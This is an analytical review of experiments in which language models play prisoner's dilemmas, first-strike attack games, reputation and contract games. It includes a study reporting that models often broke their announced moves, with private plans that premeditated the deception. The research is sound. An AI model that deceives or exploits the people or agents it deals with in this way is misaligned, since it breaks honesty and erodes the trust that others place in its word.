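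Most of the rise in the OpenAI model's cooperation rate, to 95.7 per cent, can be explained by how short the matches were. They lasted one and a third rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, made before the model had met a defection it could punish. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model as collapsing into unconditional cooperation, but it did retaliate in five cases. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when further rounds were unlikely.

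Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once. Raising the chance of ending after each round from 10 to 25 per cent also doesn't cross either threshold, so in theory Gemini's cooperation did not have to drop. A 40 per cent chance would have put δ at 0.6, where grim trigger can still sustain cooperation but tit for tat cannot.

The paper calls Gemini "strategically ruthless" and says it exploited cooperative opponents, which fits its play in the shortest games. In the longer games, the advanced Gemini model rarely broke off mutual cooperation, cooperating again at least 98 per cent of the time. It was harsh once cooperation had broken down. In the 10 per cent tournament, it cooperated only 3.4 per cent of the time after an opponent had defected on it, compared with 15.5 per cent for OpenAI's model. After it had defected on a cooperating opponent, it returned to cooperation 20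 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for OpenAI's model.

Even rare defections led to much lower scores against an unforgiving opponent. Grim trigger never defects first, yet the advanced Gemini model cooperated in only 70 per cent of its moves against it, so Gemini must have defected first in some of their matches. Gemini averaged 21.9 points a match against grim trigger and 37.7 against win-stay, lose-shift, which can return to cooperation after a defection. Each average comes from 20 matches of random length, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

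Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three. In the tournament made up mostly of language models, it cooperated 63 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for OpenAI's model and 9 per cent for Gemini. It finished with five copies, up from four, while Gemini finished with six and OpenAI with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not test Claude in matches likely to end sooner, so their results don't show whether it would still be as forgiving.

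All three models cooperated more in this tournament than OpenAI's and Gemini's models had in the other 10 per cent runs. The paper credits Gemini with recognising that its opponents were not simple automatons. But a player that only retaliates also cooperates more when its opponents defect less, and the random player, the only reliably hostile opponent, died out after three phases.

### What the written rationales show

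Payne and Alloui-Cros had two of the competing models, Claude 3 Haiku and apparently Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify a tenth of the rationales. Each model recorded whether a rationale mentioned how long the match might last and whether it guessed at the opponent's strategy. The models agreed on the first question for 84 per cent of the rationales and on the second for 87 per cent. Many of the disagreements about opponents arose because Gemini counted only explicit guesses, such as naming tit for tat, while Claude counted any response to the opponent's past moves.

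Gemini and OpenAI's models both wrote about their opponents in roughly three quarters of their rationales. Gemini wrote about time more often than OpenAI's models, but the paper's figures for this are hard to reconcile. The overall rates are about 95 per cent for Gemini and 76 per cent for OpenAI, but the breakdown by tournament comes to about 70 and 58 per cent. In the 75 per cent tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 coded rationales mentioned time, compared with three of OpenAI's ten.

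In that tournament, one OpenAI rationale cited the 75 per cent chance of the match ending after each round and recommended cooperation because it could build trust. A Gemini rationale put the expected length of the match at four rounds instead of one and a third, and Gemini then cooperated, which it hardly ever did under these conditions. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such errors show that the written reasoning shaped the move instead of justifying it afterwards.

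That is plausible, since a language model produces its answer with the rationale already in its input. But the evidence consists of correlations and a few striking examples. A better test would be to edit the rationale, for instance by correcting the expected length to one and a third, and check whether the move changes.

### Newer models

Payne later studied language models in simulated nuclear crises. Other researchers, using different designs, ran the closest tests of newer models in the repeated dilemma. Their results suggest that a company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will play.

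*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the options had neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F", and the models were told that there would be ten rounds. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5 per cent.

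Two of the models also appear in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. GPT-4o mini cooperated 87 per cent of the time in their 25 per cent tournament and 50 per cent in Affonso's games, while the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 77 and 28.5 per cent. GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative of the two in both, but the amount of cooperation depended heavily on the set-up. Affonso used different opponents, and his matches had a known end.

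Backward induction predicts defection from the first round of such a game, and only the most hostile models came close to that. GPT-5 Nano cooperated at most 2.7 per cent of the time in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and more than half the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish it for defecting. An opponent that knew this could safely exploit it by defecting in that round.

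In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write complete strategies instead of choosing one move at a time. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) each wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes under three styles of prompt. In simulated populations of 12 agents, successful agents then replaced others until only one attitude was left. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the aggressive one took over in between 2 and 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

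When noise gave each move a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggressive takeovers became more common in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, with rates between 14 and 40 per cent. The models had been asked to write good strategies, but few of these seem to have been forgiving enough to make up for frequent mistakes.

GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally produced the most aggressive. This agrees with Payne and Alloui-Cros's results but contrasts with Affonso's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Nano. However, the two newer studies measured different things. Zúñiga Bolívar assigned each strategy an attitude and measured which attitude survived, while Affonso measured what a model chose without an assigned attitude.

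### Whether the models were reciting a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games, so a language model's training data probably includes a great deal about it. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes the general objection that a model in a simulated experiment may just be reproducing published findings from its training data. If so, a model's cooperation in the tournament reflects what researchers have written about tit for tat and is little evidence of how the model would treat an adversary in a situation nobody has described.

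Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that the models know this literature, but argue that no model could have memorised matches against other language models, with random opponents and an unknown end. They add that models exposed to the same literature played very differently, and that the models' rationales responded to what opponents did.

These points show that the models weren't reciting a fixed sequence of moves, but they could still have been reciting general advice, such as "cooperate first, retaliate, and defect when the game is nearly over", which works against opponents that nobody has met before. Differences in style between the models don't rule this out, because companies train their models on the same texts and then train them further in different ways. In the rationale where it miscalculated the expected length, Gemini reproduced textbook material, naming tit for tat and listing the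 virtues that Axelrod had found in it.

One way to test the objection is to disguise the game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, did well on games with familiar names but solved only 34 per cent of anonymous games with two options per player, and only 10 per cent after seeing three solved examples. These were one-shot, zero-sum games in which the model had to calculate how often to play each option, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a repeated dilemma.

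In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, one style of prompt disguised the dilemma as a practical scenario such as a trade negotiation. Cooperation was still the most common outcome for all four models in a balanced population without noise. Many models also cooperated when Affonso used neutral labels. These results count against the idea that the words "prisoner's dilemma" cause models to cooperate.

But a model may still recognise a disguised game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. The models named the original game in a substantial share of their reasoning summaries when the disguise was milder, and much less often when it was harder. Their performance stayed largely the same, which suggests that they could work out good moves without openly recognising the game. Affonso's version is only mildly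 disguised, since it has ten rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the famous answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using several games and 12 open-weight models. The central test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can accept or refuse. In the altered version, a responder who refused got 40 points, and so should have turned down any offer below that. Only the one model trained specifically to reason set its cut-off correctly. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed one. In a separate check, swapping the order in which two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the game was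 the same.

A similar test would work in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament. When a match has a 60 per cent chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.4, too low for steady cooperation if the temptation payoff is 5. Lowering that payoff to 4 reduces grim trigger's threshold to one third, which makes cooperation possible. A model that weighs the immediate gain from defecting against the value of future cooperation should play the two games differently, whereas one that only follows a learned rule to defect in short games would defect in both.

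## Language models in a game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a game in which the victim of an attack could not retaliate, unlike in the trenches and in Axelrod's tournaments. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks.

The prompt ranked the possible results of a period without giving numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking while the other agent did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. This is the order of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S). The agents did not know how many periods the game would last. The program stopped it after ten if nobody had attacked.

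Chupilkin, who works on international relations at Oxford, compared this baseline with three variations. In one, there was a third agent. In another, the agents were told that there would be exactly ten periods. In the last, they could post non-binding public messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of every version, for a total of 320 games.

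### What deters an attack that nobody can answer

Grim trigger deters a defector with the prospect of P in every later round. In Chupilkin's game the victim never moves again, so the attacker gets T and then whatever the ended game is worth to it. If that is E per round, E takes the place of P in the condition for restraint:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δE/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − E).

With T = 5 and R = 3, the threshold for δ is 0.5 if E, the attacker's payoff per round after the game ends, is 1. This is the same as under grim trigger. The threshold falls to 0.4 if E is 0 and rises to 2/3 if E is 2. If E is 3, the attacker gets as much per round as it would have from peace, so it will attack at any δ below 1.

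An attack that leaves nobody able to retaliate is therefore not always harder to deter than one that can be punished. The attacker loses the future gains from peace, and the threat of that loss is credible because it follows from the attack itself, without anyone having to impose it. Fearon's gunslingers shoot because neither loses anything when the other dies. If each earned a living from trade with the other, they might both choose not to shoot.

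The condition assumes that each side is sure the other will hold back. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) studied this kind of game when the two sides have slightly different information about how much peace is worth, so neither can be sure what the other will do. Peace then survives only if each side would hold back even if it thought the other had a 50% chance of attacking. With E = 0, P = 1 and S = 0, this raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5. If the victim of a surprise attack loses 10, so that S = −10, the threshold rises to about 0.81. If both sides were certain of peace, S would not matter and the threshold would stay at 0.4.

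More weapons can make peace less stable because, although they reduce what an attacker can hope to gain, they also make it worse to be caught unprepared. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that extremely destructive weapons usually deter attacks, while moderately destructive ones may encourage them. The prospect of outside peacekeepers makes a war less damaging to start, but it also makes a surprise attack less harmful to the victim, which weakens the case for striking first.

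### How often the models attacked

The percentages of games that ended in war were as follows:

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars broke out in the first period, before the agents had any experience of each other. One agent attacked alone in 25 of the wars, and both attacked in the other 27. When neither agent attacked in the first period, the peace almost always lasted until the program stopped the game.

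With a third agent, there were 65 wars, 59 of which began in the first period. Of the 65, 14 had one attacker, 18 had two and 33 had three. Some increase in wars was inevitable because each extra agent might attack. If two GPT-5 Mini agents go to war 75 per cent of the time and choose independently, each attacks half the time, and three such agents would go to war in 87.5 per cent of games. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 79 of 160 in the baseline to 149 of 240. Sonnet, which had never attacked in the baseline, now had wars in six of 20 games. Its written reasons described the tenth period as a natural point to defect, although it had no information that the game would stop there.

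War broke out in every game with a known end, even among the Sonnet agents. Sixty of the 80 wars began in the first period, and the other 20 began after an average of nearly seven peaceful periods. Both agents attacked in 52 of the wars. Many of the agents wrote out the unraveling argument.

Chupilkin counted a game as a war if either agent attacked even once, which may partly explain why these results look much less cooperative than Affonso's, in which Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round. If two agents each had a 95 per cent chance of holding back in each period, only 36 per cent of their games would get through ten periods without an attack.

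The payoff ranking in the prompt was also not enough to show that the agents should attack from the start. Suppose the agents get nothing after the game ends and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. In period ten, both agents attack and get 1. In period nine, an agent that holds back gets at most 4 (3 now and 1 in period ten), while one that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5. So both attack in period nine and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier period. But if the temptation payoff is 3.5 instead of 5, holding back against a peaceful opponent is better in period nine, and the agents can keep the peace until the last period. Both sets of payoffs fit the ranking. Gemini nevertheless concluded that attacking at once was the only strategy consistent with subgame perfection. It may have been repeating the standard argument without checking whether it applied.

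### What the agents did not know

The agents faced a similar problem in the baseline, where they did not know how payoffs added up over the periods or what an ended game was worth. An agent had good reason to hold back if it expected a long game and assumed it would get nothing after an attack, but good reason to attack if it assumed only the final period counted. GPT-5 and Sonnet reasoned differently, and neither made a clear mistake. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is true of a single period. Sonnet wrote that attacking would lose it an ongoing stream of peaceful outcomes.

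Chupilkin deliberately gave the models only a ranking of outcomes, because he thought numbers would be arbitrary and might encourage the models to do arithmetic. But whether restraint is the better strategy in this game depends on the numbers. The war rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the models weigh the future, or of which would be most dangerous in a conflict with known stakes. They may only reflect how each model filled the gaps in the prompt. A better test would state the payoffs and vary E. A model that takes into account the future rounds it would lose by attacking should attack more often when E is 3 than when it is 0.

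The models' written reasons don't establish why they chose as they did. The prompt listed the fields of the answer in the order action, message and reasoning, so a model that filled them in that order chose before it wrote its explanation, though it may have reasoned beforehand without showing it. Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases and found that 50.8 per cent of those in the baseline favoured cooperation because the end was unknown, while 27.9 per cent favoured attacking as a precaution. But a peaceful game produced 20 explanations, compared with only two for a war in the first period. About 84 per cent of the baseline explanations therefore came from the 28 games without a war, so cooperative reasons could be the most common even though most baseline games ended in war.

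The differences between the versions are more reliable than the war rates themselves, because the ranking was the same in every two-agent game. The clearest result is that learning the game had a fixed end made all four models attack. Adding a third agent had a smaller effect, which is hard to see in GPT-5 and Gemini because they were already attacking in nearly every game.

### Why talk might help

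Public messages reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34. Nearly all of the reduction came from Gemini, which went from 18 wars to 10, and GPT-5 Mini, which went from 15 to 6. GPT-5 had one fewer war, and Sonnet had none with or without messages.

According to Chupilkin, the messages helped the agents build trust and agree on informal rules. One GPT-5 agent promised to announce any attack one period in advance. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, while Gemini emphasised shared gains. But GPT-5 argued for attacking in 48.6 per cent of its messages, and in one it simply announced that it was about to attack.

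The timing of the wars makes it doubtful that the messages themselves reassured the agents. According to Chupilkin, agents could not read each other's messages until the next period. Yet wars in the first period, before any agent had read a message, fell from 51 to 33. After that period, there was one war in the baseline and one with messages. Perhaps the agents expected that talking later would make peace easier to keep, or perhaps the mention of communication made them more cooperative.

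Only seven of the 34 wars with messages had two attackers, compared with 27 of 52 in the baseline. Chupilkin took this as a sign that communication was especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. Much of the difference is to be expected when agents attack less often, because two attacks are then less likely to coincide.

Non-binding talk can probably still prevent some wars. It should not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by attacking no matter what the other says. But future rounds can change the incentives. If δ is 0.9 and agents earn nothing after the game ends, lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each agent, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings only 5. An agent that expects an attack still does better to attack too. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt, in which the main obstacle to peace is each agent's fear that the other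 will attack.

Even then, an agent that plans to attack would also promise peace, as Aumann objected in 1990. Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this objection in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Their argument is easiest to follow in the simpler model they later published in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011).

Suppose peace is worth 0 to each side. Attacking has a private cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95. A side gains 5 by attacking a peaceful opponent and loses 100 if it is attacked while holding back. A side with a cost below 5 will attack even if it expects peace. Only about one in 19 has such a low cost, but the risk of meeting one is enough to make a side with a cost below 10 attack as well. That raises the risk enough to make a side with a cost below 15 attack, and so on until every side attacks.

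Suppose both sides announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before they choose. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most aggressive and the most peaceful sides both say "Dove", since they mainly want the other side to hold back. Those in between, with costs from about 30 to 39 in this example, say "Hawk" because they care more about knowing what the other side will do, so that they can do the same. If both say "Hawk", they keep the peace, but if only one does, they fight. When both say "Dove", the peaceful ones hold back and accept the risk that the other side is lying.

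This works because the sides in the middle have identified themselves, so a peaceful side that hears "Dove" is less likely to be facing an attacker, and the chain of fear stops. In the example, talk raises the chance of peace from zero to about 35 per cent. If a surprise attack gains only 1 instead of 5, the chance is about 52 per cent. It approaches certainty as the gain shrinks towards zero, when almost nobody wants to attack a peaceful opponent.

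Talk can't help if the two sides ignore what they hear, and ignoring it is always an equilibrium too. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) describes a model in which this is the only possible result, because every sender wants the other side to be as cooperative as possible and so has no reason to say "Hawk".

Experiments with people suggest that fear is a common motive for striking first. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), players could "deactivate" an opponent, who then lost all past earnings and could no longer strike back. Players did not attack out of pure nastiness, but they strongly feared that others would. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), with 176 participants, also found that fear, but not spite, led to attacks. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) used a game in which one side was growing stronger, and found that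 both communication and repeated interaction made war less likely.

The best evidence on language models comes from experiments in which the agents could read messages before they acted. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played a Stag Hunt together. Cooperation rose from zero to 96.7 per cent when each model could first send a single word.

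*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in repeated games with stated payoffs. Messages raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But in one of the games, Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so fear of the other player can't explain the improvement there. Without messages, some of the models switched actions nearly every round. The messages seem to have made their play steadier, which may account for much of the gain in the other games too.

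Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a game where four players pay into a common pot and can punish one another at a cost. When the pot was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When it was multiplied by four, everyone contributed and the average payoff rose from 458 to 480. If the four players share the pot equally, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token in the first case but the whole token in the second, so holding back no longer gains anything.

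## Reputation among agents that keep meeting new opponents

An agent that will never meet its attacker again cannot retaliate, but other agents can punish the attacker if they learn of the attack. The attacker then has to weigh today's gain against how future opponents will treat it. In the trenches of the First World War, a departing battalion briefed its replacement, so the enemy in effect faced one lasting opponent. Strangers who meet in a market or on a network need another way to share what they know about past opponents.

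Other agents are willing to cooperate with an agent known for keeping agreements and afraid to defy one known for carrying out threats. An extortionist needs both reputations. The target in the earlier example gives up 4 units to avoid losing 10 only if it believes that the threatener will punish a refusal and leave it alone once it complies.

### How a small doubt makes a threat believable

Economists study reputations for toughness with a story about a chain store. The chain has shops in 20 towns, as in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees what happened to the ones before it. An entrant gains 0.5 if the chain accommodates it and loses 0.5 if the chain starts a price war. The chain earns 2 in a town where nobody enters, nothing where it accommodates an entrant, and −1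 where it fights. (These payoffs follow the pattern in *Chain store paradox*, a set of lecture slides.)

If the chain and its competitors all reason backward from the last town, all 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will accommodate. Fighting in the town before therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain will accommodate there too, and the same reasoning applies to every town back to the first. Cooperation fails in the same way when both players know which round is the last. Yet fighting the first entrant costs the chain 1, and would bring in 38 if it deterred the other 19 competitors. Reinhard Selten, who published this chain-store paradox in 1978, didn't believe real competitors would all enter. He thought they would stay out after seeing a few price wars.

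The argument depends on every competitor being certain that the chain prefers accommodating to fighting. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small doubt about the chain's payoffs. Suppose the competitors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary, "weak" chain now has a reputation to protect, because accommodating even one entrant would prove that it is weak.

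In the last town, a weak chain accommodates a competitor that enters, so only a tough chain would fight. The competitor would gain as much from being accommodated as it would lose in a fight, so it stays out if it thinks the chain is more than 50 per cent likely to be tough.

With two towns left, a weak chain may fight in order to look tough. It can't do so every time, because the last competitor would then learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the suspicion to 0.5, the level at which the last competitor is undecided. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after a fight is the suspicion beforehand, p, divided by the overall chance of a fight, so that chance must be p/0.5. The competitor in the first of the two towns stays out if the chance of a fight is above 0.5, which means p above 0.25.

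Each additional town halves the threshold, so with n towns left it is 0.5ⁿ. That is about 1.6 per cent with six towns left and 0.8 per cent with seven. A suspicion of 1 per cent therefore deters entry as long as at least seven towns remain. The first 14 competitors stay out without the chain having to fight any of them.

The 15th competitor enters and faces a 32 per cent chance of a fight (0.01 divided by 0.5⁵), nearly all of it because a weak chain might bluff. If the chain fights, the suspicion that it is not weak rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and the next competitor stays out half the time. If the chain accommodates, everyone knows it is weak and all the remaining competitors enter.

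How well a doubt deters entrants depends on what they stand to gain and lose. If an entrant gained 0.9 from being let in and lost only 0.1 in a price war, a 1 per cent suspicion that the chain was strong would deter entry only while at least 44 towns remained. If everyone knows that the chain is weak, Selten's paradox applies however many towns it has.

### Why a partner's record may not be enough

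Cooperation can also spread through reputation. Under direct reciprocity, the agent you helped or harmed treats you the same way in return, while under indirect reciprocity another agent does so because it heard about your behavior through gossip or read about it in a public review. An agent that expects to play again therefore has a reason to behave well now, even if its next opponent is new.

However, a record of an agent's past moves can be misleading. Suppose C cheats D, and in the next round B meets C and defects to punish it. A then meets B and sees that B defected. If A takes B for a cheat and defects too, B is worse off for having punished C. An agent that foresees this won't punish C, and C can go on cheating. A also needs to see C's record to judge B fairly, and may need to see D's to judge C.

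One rule that uses this information is called standing. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting on a partner in good standing. Agents can therefore punish a cheat by defecting without losing their own standing.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule like this makes cooperation a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every threat is credible, if agents can see the whole chain of records and are likely enough to play again. When agents can see only their partner's own record, the paper proves only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

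### Language models with changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues then tested whether language models could use such records. In four games, they compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players could each pay into a pot that was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, so a player got back only half of what it put in. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the seller with the lower price received that price plus 2 and the other received it minus 2, so each had a reason to undercut. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns or keep them.

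The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. Every combination of models played three times, and each model made 8,586 decisions.

Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, while under reputation each player met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version of reputation also showed the records of the partner's past partners, and of their partners. The chance of another round was 0.8 under both repetition and reputation, well above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation with these prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Mediation let players hand their move to a third party, and contracts let them agree on payments that depended on what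 each player did.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. A score of 0 means they earned as much as they would have if everyone had defected, and 100 means as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
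| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 | 99.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each cooperative move adds the same amount to the players' total, so those two columns also show cooperation rates. Under repetition and reputation, later rounds count for less. In the trust game, the total depends only on whether the first player invests, so that column shows how often it did.

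Without any mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Reputation was roughly half as effective as repetition, and the fuller records made the results worse, although in theory they should help. The models punished defection by defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought an agent little benefit.

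Many of the records were bad from the start. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut its partner 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round. Those defections went on record for later partners to punish. The Gemini versions defected less at the start but ended up with the lowest average payoffs under both forms of reputation, although they had the best overall results in the rest of the study.

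Changing partners also makes it easier for free-riders to go unpunished, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. A reputation system works only if many players judge the same dispute correctly, whereas a player facing one opponent has to interpret only that opponent's moves. An AI judge sorted the models' written reasons and found uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 per cent of those given under reputation. It found reciprocity in none of those, but in some of the reasons given under repetition.

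The models may also have had trouble using long histories, since they cooperated more under reputation when they saw fewer past rounds. But they also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though this weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. This suggests that much of their behaviour was not a response to that incentive.

Reputation did much better in the Stag Hunt, where players have no temptation to defect against a partner who cooperates. When Tewolde and colleagues also ran this game, the average payoff rose from 3.67 in the single game to 4.96 when players saw their partner's record, close to the 5 that each gets when both cooperate. Repetition (4.79), mediation (4.71) and contracts (4.33) raised it less. Players in a Stag Hunt only need to be confident that their partner will cooperate, and the partner's record can give them that confidence.

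### What selection did

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn the most. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gained share over 1,000 steps. In the single game, this made outcomes worse because cooperative models like GPT-4o died out. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the models that cooperated poorly died out, and the remaining models achieved almost the full gain.

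Success in a mixed population did not always predict which models survived. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second most successful model and finished second from last, after the models it had profited from became less common.

This is encouraging for repetition, which went from 58.7 to 99.2 per cent without an outside enforcer. But the simulation included only six existing models, so it did not test whether somebody could build a new agent to exploit the cooperative population that emerged. Tewolde and colleagues could not run it for reputation, because a player's results depended on the whole sequence of partners it met and could not be split into separate match-ups. The study therefore leaves open whether selection would also improve the results for reputation.

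### Moving the need for trust to a third party

A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma with a public plan. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both, and each gets a payoff of 2. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. A player that doesn't delegate therefore gets at most 1 and can't exploit one that does.

A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose a player that defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Defecting on a cooperator now brings 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better to cooperate, whatever it expects the other to do.

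The models wrote the plans and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts they proposed made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

Instead of trusting each other, the players have to trust whoever carries out the plan or collects the payment. A mediator could take a bribe or favour one side, and a contract is worth little if a defector can refuse to pay. In the experiment, software carried out every plan and payment without fail. The high scores therefore show that the models can make good use of a reliable enforcer, which adversaries often lack.

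Enforced contracts can still be unfair. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had kept their money. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### Broken announcements and trust ratings

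Agents can also earn a reputation by doing what they said they would do. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and chose its real move after seeing all the announcements. It then rated each of the others from 1 (sure to defect or lie) to 5 (reliable), and its prompt for the next round included these ratings. The same five agents stayed together throughout, so the study did not test whether the ratings would help an agent that had never played with the others.

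How often a model departed from its announced move depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 per cent of the time in one game and 15.3 per cent in another. The range was 0 to 61.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.2 to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model's private plan already described the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but note that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move.

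The highest figures for GPT-5.2 came from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. Each can order a cheap dish, worth 5 and costing 2, or an expensive one, worth 10 and costing 8. The expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's pleasure and only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so everyone is tempted to order it. If they all do, each ends up with 2, instead of the 3 they would each get if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

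An agent that breaks its announcement is not always betraying the other agents. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2 each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and got almost 3 each.

The trust ratings were also a poor guide to cooperation. The Llama agents, who cooperated nearly every time, gave each other an average of 1.07 out of 5. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents dined together, they ordered the expensive dish throughout, but their ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 once they began to announce it honestly. The ratings measured whether an agent's words predicted its actions, not whether it would cooperate when it could gain by defecting.

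Honesty sometimes came with more cooperation. In a public goods game, groups of Claude agents broke their word every time in the first round and only 8 per cent of the time in the last. Their average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, which means each agent was contributing about two of its five tokens. GPT-5.2 agents became just as honest in the same game, but they truthfully announced that they would contribute almost nothing.

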